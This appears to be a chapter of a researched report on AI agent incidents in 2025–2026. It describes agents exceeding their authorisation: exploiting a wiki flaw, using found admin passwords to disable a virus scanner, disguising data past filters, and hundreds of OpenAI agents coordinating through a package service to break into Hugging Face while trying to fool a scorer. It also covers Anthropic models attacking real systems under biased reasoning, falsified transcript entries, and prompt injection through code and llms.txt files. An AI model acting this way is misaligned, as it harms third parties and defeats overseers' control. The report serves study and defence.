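In this case the agent noticed its mistake and reported it, which seems to be unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, 39% of which involved deletion. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of those where it was known whether the user could recover the files, some or all of the loss was permanent. People seldom report accidents they can fix quickly, so these percentages probably overstate how bad a typical accident is.

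### When an agent meets a refusal

The PocketOS agent looked for another credential after the first one failed. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes experiments on this kind of response. Irregular invented a firm called MegaCorp, set up real servers and applications for it, and gave agents built on commercial models three routine jobs.

In the first job, a user asked when MegaCorp's chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a shareholders' report on the company wiki, but the agents' account could not open it. An analyst agent reported this to the lead agent supervising it. The lead agent would not accept this and later ordered the analyst to use every exploit it could. The analyst found a flaw in the wiki's software, gained administrator access and returned the restricted information.

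In the second job, a user asked the agent on a backup server to download a file that turned out to be malware, and the server's virus scanner blocked it. The agent tried to switch off the scanner but lacked permission, so it used an administrator's password it found in an unrelated script. In the third job, a user who falsely claimed management's approval asked two agents that wrote social media posts to publish a password. When a filter blocked the post, the agents in some runs disguised the password until it got through.

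The standing instructions pushed the agents hard to persist, though none mentioned hacking. Irregular told the lead agent, "Do not take no for an answer!" It also told the agent to be "ruthless" about requirements and to have obstacles worked around creatively. The backup agent's instructions called downloads highly urgent and told it not to accept errors for any reason. One of the agents writing posts was told never to stop until the post was up.

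Irregular defends this language as standard practice because it makes agents finish more of their tasks. Some of it is standard, but telling a supervisor to reject every refusal goes well beyond ordinary encouragement. The user was also malicious in two of the three jobs. Irregular reports the behaviour only in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and gives no rates. The agents usually refused to publish the password, and the backup agent was also likely to stop when the scanner blocked the file. The experiments show that agents can treat a refusal as an obstacle, but not how much the wording contributed to this, because Irregular did not compare these instructions with milder ones.

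*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) isolates the causes better. It separates technical permission (the system won't stop an action) from delegation (somebody assigned the work). In one test, two agents each had to finish a software release on shared machines. Each could cancel the other's jobs, though it was assigned only its own. Two research groups' agents might be in this position if they shared a cluster account.

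The agents' permissions stayed the same throughout, but their behaviour varied widely. When the agent's list of possible actions left out the other agent's jobs, none of three models interfered in any of 52 episodes per condition, even though the tool to do so was available. When the list included those jobs and stated what interfering would achieve, and the reward depended on beating the other agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, refused to interfere in every one of their 100 episodes. Few clusters would reward agents for beating one another, so the high figures don't predict ordinary behaviour. But an operator can't predict much about what an agent will do from its permissions alone.

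Agents also exceed their authorization when they are not competing. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that they did so in 19.2% of tasks, and that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the rate. One agent searched its user's home directory, read a private finance file and then ran out of steps before finishing its task.

### Rewards for finishing

An agent's training may encourage this persistence. Suppose a training task gives one point if the tests pass and nothing otherwise. An agent that stops to report a missing permission gets zero, while one that works around the restriction and passes the tests gets the point. Over many tasks, training would favour working around restrictions unless somebody penalised it. Instructions like Irregular's encourage the same behaviour.

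Records of real use fit this explanation, though they can't prove it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 confirmed safety failures from public issue reports. It found that the most serious failures happened during ordinary tasks, and that agents tended to put the appearance of success ahead of doing the work correctly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions. In about a tenth of the episodes of misalignment it found, the agent did more than the developer had asked. Sometimes the developer had only asked a question, and the agent took it as permission to change the code.

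Making agents more cautious can greatly reduce the useful work they do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in 648 cases where they could choose between a slow authorized route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Separating planning from execution reduced overstepping, but the agents finished tasks cleanly far less often.

### Six agents with their own machines and email

Agents can also do harm by being too obliging. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study led from Northeastern University, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open-source program OpenClaw. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an isolated virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to a chat server. They could run any command, some with administrator rights. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried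 to make them fail. The pressure to persist came mostly from these researchers rather than from standing instructions like Irregular's.

One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, told an agent called Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but she kept asking, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup. She agreed, and Ash followed good practice by asking her to confirm before the destructive step. She did, although she had no right to approve it. The reset cut Ash off from its email until its owner reinstalled the software. Ash reported that the password was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server.

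In another case, a similarly obliging agent gave a stranger to the mailbox a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them. Less dramatic requests led to permanent changes. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. On a shared cluster, such scripts could keep querying the scheduler for months. Nobody set an end point when two agents were told to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, and cost little.

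Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents were less independent than they may seem from this list. They often got stuck setting up their own software, their scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and people initiated most of their actions.

### What a fixed script would have done

Many engineers would call such incidents ordinary software failures, as Amazon did publicly after an outage at its cloud division in December 2025. Engineers there had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, as The Decoder reported. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual changes. It added that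 the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

A similar dispute followed outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026. Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference to AI was removed before the meeting that discussed them. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the user, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Both accounts of the Kiro outage could be true, since the role could have allowed too much access and the agent could still have made a bad choice in using it.

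A fair way to test the objection is to imagine a fixed script, one that always runs the same steps, with the same permissions.

| Case | What a fixed script would probably have done |
|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Stopped when its time ran out |
| ROME | Mined nothing, unless somebody had written mining into it |
| Replit | Deleted the data, if one of its steps pointed at the live database |
| PocketOS | Stopped at the credential that did not match |
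| 48,218 files | Deleted the same files, if it had the same bug |
| MegaCorp's wiki | Reported that it could not open the document |
| Ash's email | Reported that it could not delete the message |

The objection holds for Replit and for the 48,218 files. In the second case, the agent wrote a clean-up script that was meant to avoid following links but missed the Windows kind, as Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains. Human programmers make that mistake too. But a fixed script has usually been run somewhere before, whereas the agent wrote a new one and ran it immediately next to live data. In the other five cases, a fixed script would have stopped or done nothing unusual, because it could not have looked for another way.

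In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested part of the objection by rebuilding 96 reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the project's tests used the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents on five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The researchers also counted 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 of which had no attacker.

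Wang and colleagues could not see the companies' logs, so their results show that a cause is enough to produce the harm, but not that it did so in the actual incidents. The results still give the objection considerable support, because most of the harm disappeared when the researchers removed an ordinary hazard, as an engineer would for a script.

The results also show why an agent is harder to test than a fixed script. A script normally does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs, so one trial on a copy can expose the fault. An agent that makes a mistake in 18% of runs has a 37% chance of avoiding it in five trials (0.82⁵). Unlike a script, however, an agent can read a warning. When Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool output naming the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that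 did not mention the hazard left the rate between 83% and 98%. A specific warning helps only if somebody already knows about the hazard.

Railway's API had always deleted volumes immediately, and customers' scripts relied on it to carry out the commands they sent. The person writing such a script decided beforehand which volume it would delete, whereas the PocketOS agent decided while it was running and used a token that nobody had meant it to use.

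## Agents that reached organisations which had granted nothing (2026)

The people in the previous section who lost data had given an agent some access. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of organisations that had given them none, and several of those organisations did not notice. The agents were working on exercises their developers had set, some of which tested hacking skill while others only required finding published statistics. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations.

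### How OpenAI's agents came to work together

From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

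The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a piece of secret data called the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

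Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave the sandboxes a shared package service, which kept copies of software packages and fetched new ones from the internet. Wijk and colleagues point out that the service's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. An agent could therefore see traces of what other agents had installed and leave something there for them to find.

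On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could do. A flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way to take anything, and the makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898, or 22%. (It is odd that this figure is the lower of the two. Either the makers' estimate is too high, or models have found some correct answers by routes the makers did not intend.)

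Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved (93 ÷ 198 compared with 7 ÷ 700). An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything, but they held back from submitting them because they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting these flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

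Hundreds of agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, occasionally under pressure. A recruiter told one reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

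The agents were less well coordinated than one might infer from the numbers. They overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Another agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

### What the agents reached

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. Others spent the day trying to open accounts and requesting access to private datasets, and a few of them got access.

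Early on 11 July the agent that had found the credentials made a Hugging Face server return files it should have kept private. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in this period took part.

The agents then moved laterally, going from a single data-processing program to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used systems belonging to people with no connection to Hugging Face or the test. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own network.

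| Whose system | What the agents reached | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 data-processing programs, production credentials, private datasets and four private code repositories | A barrier between datasets that users upload and code that production machines run |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | The customer's application, which became a base for the attack | A login |
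| A user of a storage service that OpenAI does not name | The user's account, which the agents used to store credentials and tools | Secrecy, because the user's credential was already public |
| OpenAI | Administrator control of a research cluster | A patch for a published flaw, and a barrier between the package service and other systems |

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The attack weakened greatly around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the test shut them down, but could not establish what. Hugging Face locked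 out the rest on 13 July.

The two main accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues infer that most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already certain that their task had no solution to steal. The agents copied private files from CyberGym, a related hacking test, but either motive could explain that.

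Wijk and colleagues' version seems better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote to one another at the time. There was far too much material for three people to read, however, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out being misled by this model, which was one of the two that took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

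### What training had rewarded

The agents had started behaving this way two months earlier. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, which the agent could not open from its sandbox. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get out of the sandbox through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to get onto the internet.

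When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had been rewarding similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and got the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that had no setting for the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and also got the reward.

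The previous section suggested, on indirect evidence, that scoring agents for finishing would teach them to work around restrictions. Here the developer has examples from its own records. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, such probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply.

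The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely the agent was to end up on the message board. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to work through a holiday weekend, because such long runs require persistence.

### A test that was online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

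Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In most of them it presumably never came across a real target, so this rate is not the chance that a Claude agent attacks somebody when it has the opportunity.

Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiments, had built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines had a live internet connection. Neither company checked the set-up before the tests began. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes, whereas Anthropic's only had to use the connection they already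 had.

Other faults in the tests made an attack more likely. None of the prompts listed the systems that belonged to the exercise. In three of the four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target, so it searched elsewhere. It had instructions to break into a machine it had not yet found, and its developer had told it that it could not reach anything outside the simulation.

| Model | What it reached | How it treated signs that the target was real |
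|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | A third party's machine, further credentials and one person's details | Assumed that the machine was part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The database of a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran its malicious package, and a security company's database | Argued that everything was simulated |
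| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 run is the most forgivable. The test gave the model no way to leave the task. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally disabled its own target and tried to leave eight times before it attacked anybody.

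Mythos 5's conduct is much harder to excuse. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money to buy a number. It eventually found a free email service that did not require one. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if this were the real internet. It later dismissed that concern, arguing among other things that the year shown on the systems, 2026, was a sign that they were staged. It published the package, which stayed online for about an hour.

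In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, mainly because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single outputs from the run, without the history, to other copies of Mythos 5, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

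Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In tests using the same method, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The results were worse for the research model, which carried on in most of the repeats, although its decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July report.

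These experiments are better evidence than the transcripts alone because they show the effect of changing one thing, but they cover only a few runs. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, so testing agents does not inevitably lead to such incidents.

### Agents looking up statistics

In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that other OpenAI agents, which had not been given a hacking task, had probed three public websites for weaknesses while trying to retrieve ordinary data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). The sites belonged to a digital library at the University of New Mexico, to Data USA, which publishes American government statistics, and to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents visited them between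 25 May and 21 June.

Each time, the agents first requested the data in the normal way. When they got errors, they looked for a flaw that would let them in. They seem to have failed at the library and at Data USA. At the Australian institute, a firewall blocked them, and they took the file from the institute's test site. The file was public, so nothing confidential got out. CNN's report on Transluce's findings called all three attempts unsuccessful. That is fair if success means exploiting a flaw, but at the Australian institute the agents bypassed the site's controls on automated visitors and got the file they wanted.

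Transluce found few probes and no evidence that any of them exploited a weakness. The attribution is less firm for New Mexico, because Transluce linked only the Australian and Data USA cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Transluce had only public traces, and the agents may have made requests that left none.

The agents behaved much like the one in the first section's invented example, which used another laboratory's password to fetch a missing calibration file. The earliest clear case Transluce found dates from 6 March, when an agent searching for statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand tried a more elaborate method each time one failed.

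A more serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman), citing the prime minister's statement, reports that in June an OpenAI agent researching health spending got past blocks on the Medicare statistics portal, opened public and non-public files, and wrote its own files there. OpenAI attributed the activity to an internal evaluation and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It described the information as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's defence minister called the impact relatively minor, which seems right as far as the data goes, but the agent did not need to write files to a government server to look up health spending.

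Nobody yet knows how many organisations these agents reached. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) reported on a 48-hour review of the public evidence, done for the security company Asymmetric Security. They found that agents had got into some test versions of websites and had probed others, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the researchers could not rule out access to sensitive data. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions a German-language wiki that OpenAI agents had taken over. OpenAI has sent notices to more than 100 organisations, but that number does not show how many of them an agent got into.

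### How often agents go out of bounds

Evaluators can estimate how often agents exceed their task by running a model through the same kind of test many times. This gives better figures than counting incidents, which come to light unevenly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took out-of-scope actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%.

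Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The institute's figures and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves four times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's figures are shares of runs and Anthropic's are shares of scenarios, and no model appears in both sets to link the two scales. Anthropic also counted only one kind of overstepping, the use of outside credentials or files.

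A rate also depends on how much opportunity and reason the test gives the agent to exceed its permitted scope. A weakened sandbox adds opportunity, and an impossible task adds a reason. Anthropic built a version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in that test, whereas it scored 39% on another of the company's tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take such an action about 30% of the time in the rebuilt incident.

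Comparing models on a single test is more reliable, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is decent evidence of improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Even a 3.1% rate matters when a developer starts tens of thousands of agents at once. If 10,000 runs each offered the same opening as Anthropic's weakened sandbox, agents would use it in 310 of them at that rate.

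### Whether cheating spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour may also depend on the agents around it. On the message board, more than 90% of the active agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and long runs.

The board alone does not show that agents corrupted one another, because most were already looking for a way to cheat when they reached it. A fairer test would start with agents that rarely cheat when they work alone, let some of them see a teammate cheat and get away with it, and compare how often the two groups cheat afterwards.

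If cheating does spread in this way, an operator cannot rely on a cheating rate measured in agents that work alone. At a rate of 1%, about five agents in a group of 500 would cheat independently, and others may then copy them.

### Negligence or misalignment

The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame lax sandboxes and negligence for what happened. Ajeya Cotra and OpenAI itself see it as misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

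There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was negligent. It connected every sandbox to a single service with a route to the internet, and it set tasks that nobody had shown to be possible. It also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June its staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to pass notes and reach other machines, and advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were passing notes again.

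If anything, Anthropic and Irregular have a weaker defence. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is easy, and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

A bad sandbox explains how an agent could get out, but not why it would then attack somebody. Those who blame negligence can answer that the developers had told these agents to hack and had removed the safeguards that would have stopped them. OpenAI's own experiments lend this some support. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and tools that its customers' agents use, the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary results. OpenAI could have taken this easy precaution in the original test but did not.

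But the same result shows that the model's restraint depended heavily on its instructions, so a university that writes its own may not get the same restraint. Filters would have blocked the hacking, but their absence gave no agent a reason to attack Hugging Face. The instructions had also limited the agents to one flaw in one program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

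Anthropic's agents are easier to excuse, because their developer had told them that the setting was fictional. That mostly excuses Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted one, a careless error that at least responds to correction. The instruction does little to excuse Mythos 5, because stronger evidence that the setting was real hardly changed what it did. Anthropic's change of mind deserves some weight, because the company had an interest in blaming a misconfigured test and gave up that explanation after looking more closely.

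The agents that were looking for health statistics are the hardest for the negligence side to explain. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, and the obstacle was often only an error message. They did little damage, but they did it during the kind of work that people routinely give to agents.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right about who was responsible, since a company that runs a test is responsible for what gets out of it, whatever the agents were trying to do. Their argument is weaker if they mean that better sandboxes would be enough. A sound sandbox would have protected Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's agents attacked. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which a sound sandbox would not have helped because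 the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. During that test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

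## Attackers who exploit agents' access or take over idle machines (2025–2026)

Most of the agents described so far did harm without an attacker's help, but an attacker can get similar results by steering an agent that an organisation already trusts. Such an agent is a more valuable target than any single machine because whoever steers it gains all its access and acts through an account whose activity looks routine. Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March that agents were making it harder to distinguish a trusted co-worker from an insider threat.

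Attackers also run their own agents, which need computing power. An idle GPU can therefore be worth hijacking for that power as well as for access to the network.

### Instructions in downloaded code and documentation

An attacker can steer somebody else's agent through prompt injection. Earlier research mostly studied this in web browsing and search. Zheng and colleagues found that 77.2% of agent users on the Harvard cluster fetched outside material, but only 15.6% of all agent users had an agent search the web, while 58.1% had one copy code from a hosting site or install a software package. In under four weeks, 13.1% fetched outside material more than a hundred times.

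On a research cluster, a planted instruction is most likely to arrive in a project's introductory notes, a bug report or a set-up script. An agent opens these files to find out what to do next, so it can't easily tell a planted instruction from a real one. Of the agent users, 16.3% also ran extensions such as plugins. Many of these contain other people's code or instructions, and they act with the researcher's identity. The Harvard figures measure exposure, not how much of the fetched material was malicious.

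In July 2025 someone inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into Amazon Q, a coding assistant with 927,289 installations, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'*. Amazon distributed the altered version, but an error in the added code kept it from running. A person who claimed responsibility said the error was deliberate and meant as a warning, which would mean that customers avoided harm only because the intruder chose not to cause it.

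Documentation can also mislead an agent when nobody has planted malicious instructions in it. Many companies now publish instruction files, named llms.txt, that help AI agents use their websites and software. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study by Israeli researchers of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, or about one in 52, a file referred to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports 227 faulty commands in these files.

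Anyone could register the missing package names and decide what an agent following the instructions would receive. The researchers registered a handful and published harmless packages that only reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had started installations. Some of these may have run in sandboxes with nothing worth stealing, so the count does not measure the damage a real attacker would have done.

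Mondo reports that an instruction file from Clerk, a company that makes login software, named a package that did not exist, and that a stranger registered the name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk corrected the file, and nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone.

Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection because the instruction can be harmless and come from a legitimate company. It becomes dangerous when someone else later claims the name, but a filter that looks for malicious text will find nothing wrong with it. Deliberate injections in these files seem rare at present. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covered 584,107 files and found injections in only a few.

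Better filters will not solve the problem for other kinds of text either. The security company Darktrace reports in *NIST Just Proved It* (2026) that researchers at the US standards institute argue no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Darktrace sells a rival approach, so it benefits from this conclusion. Still, an organisation that lets its agents read outside material should expect a prompt injection to succeed eventually.

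### The attacks on East Asian universities

In September 2026 an attacker used AI agents against universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program for testing whether systems can withstand a break-in. The attacker gave them a list of addresses and a goal, "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine), and the agents chose the steps themselves. Amazon reconstructed the campaign, and Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes Amazon's findings.

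The agents spent most of their time on attempts that failed. At one university, they spent about 16 hours on a database that did not require a password, but they never gained control of the machine. Elsewhere, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords without success.

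The agents got in through MONAI Label, an open-source application that helps medical researchers annotate images. It had a flaw, unknown to its developers, that let a visitor write files to parts of the server that should have been off limits. The agents were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they started mapping the application's functions. In a later session, they used the flaw to take full control of the server.

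The title of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* oversimplifies this, since the 11 minutes cover only the first of those sessions and leave out about 22 hours of failure. A human attacker might have given up in that time or moved on to an easier target. The agents' persistence required very little from the operator, and it matters at least as much as their speed.

In one session, the operator intervened to give the agents a connection into a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had entered that network through the same flaw. Amazon attributes the campaign to a China-linked group with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone of the records and the choice of targets.

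The campaign began on 8 September. MONAI Label's developers published a warning on 18 November and a corrected version on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). Administrators who relied on patching therefore had no fix to install for 75 days after the campaign began.

Other safeguards could have helped in the meantime. The developers advise users to keep the server off untrusted networks, require a login, and run the application under an account without administrator rights. The intruder's commands ran with full administrator rights, so the application was evidently not running under a restricted account. If it had been, the flaw would still have let the agents in, but they would have controlled much less.

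### Research servers outside central IT

A research group can set up an application like MONAI Label in an afternoon. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre that serves public institutions in Texas, describes how academics and students put AI tools and notebook servers on departmental machines, often with default settings and without telling central IT. Central staff can't patch servers they don't know about, but an attacker's agent will find those servers by trying every address the university owns.

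The Texas centre was commenting on a different campaign, which the security company Palo Alto Networks had analysed in July. In that campaign, a single operator's agent tried more than 460 targets and compromised none by itself, though the operator broke into three by hand. Two of the agent's more promising attempts failed because one application had automatic login switched off and another required users to sign in. The analysts thought these ordinary settings had only narrowly stopped the agent.

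JADEPUFFER was an extortion operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. According to Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER*, the agent entered through an exposed server for building AI applications, which still had a flaw published in 2025. It searched the server for credentials and found a file store with an unchanged default password. It then attacked a separate production server that used a default key, and encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records. The first server was valuable mainly for what it led to, since servers of this kind tend to hold keys to the other services they connect.

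The success rate of such attacks is hard to estimate. Help Net Security reports that the largest group of criminals found using Cairn reached its goal in roughly one task in ten, and that its successes took just under 23 hours on average. Another group breached 10 of the 25 organisations it attacked. These rates can't be compared with each other or with the 460 failures, because some attackers chose their targets carefully while others took whatever they found.

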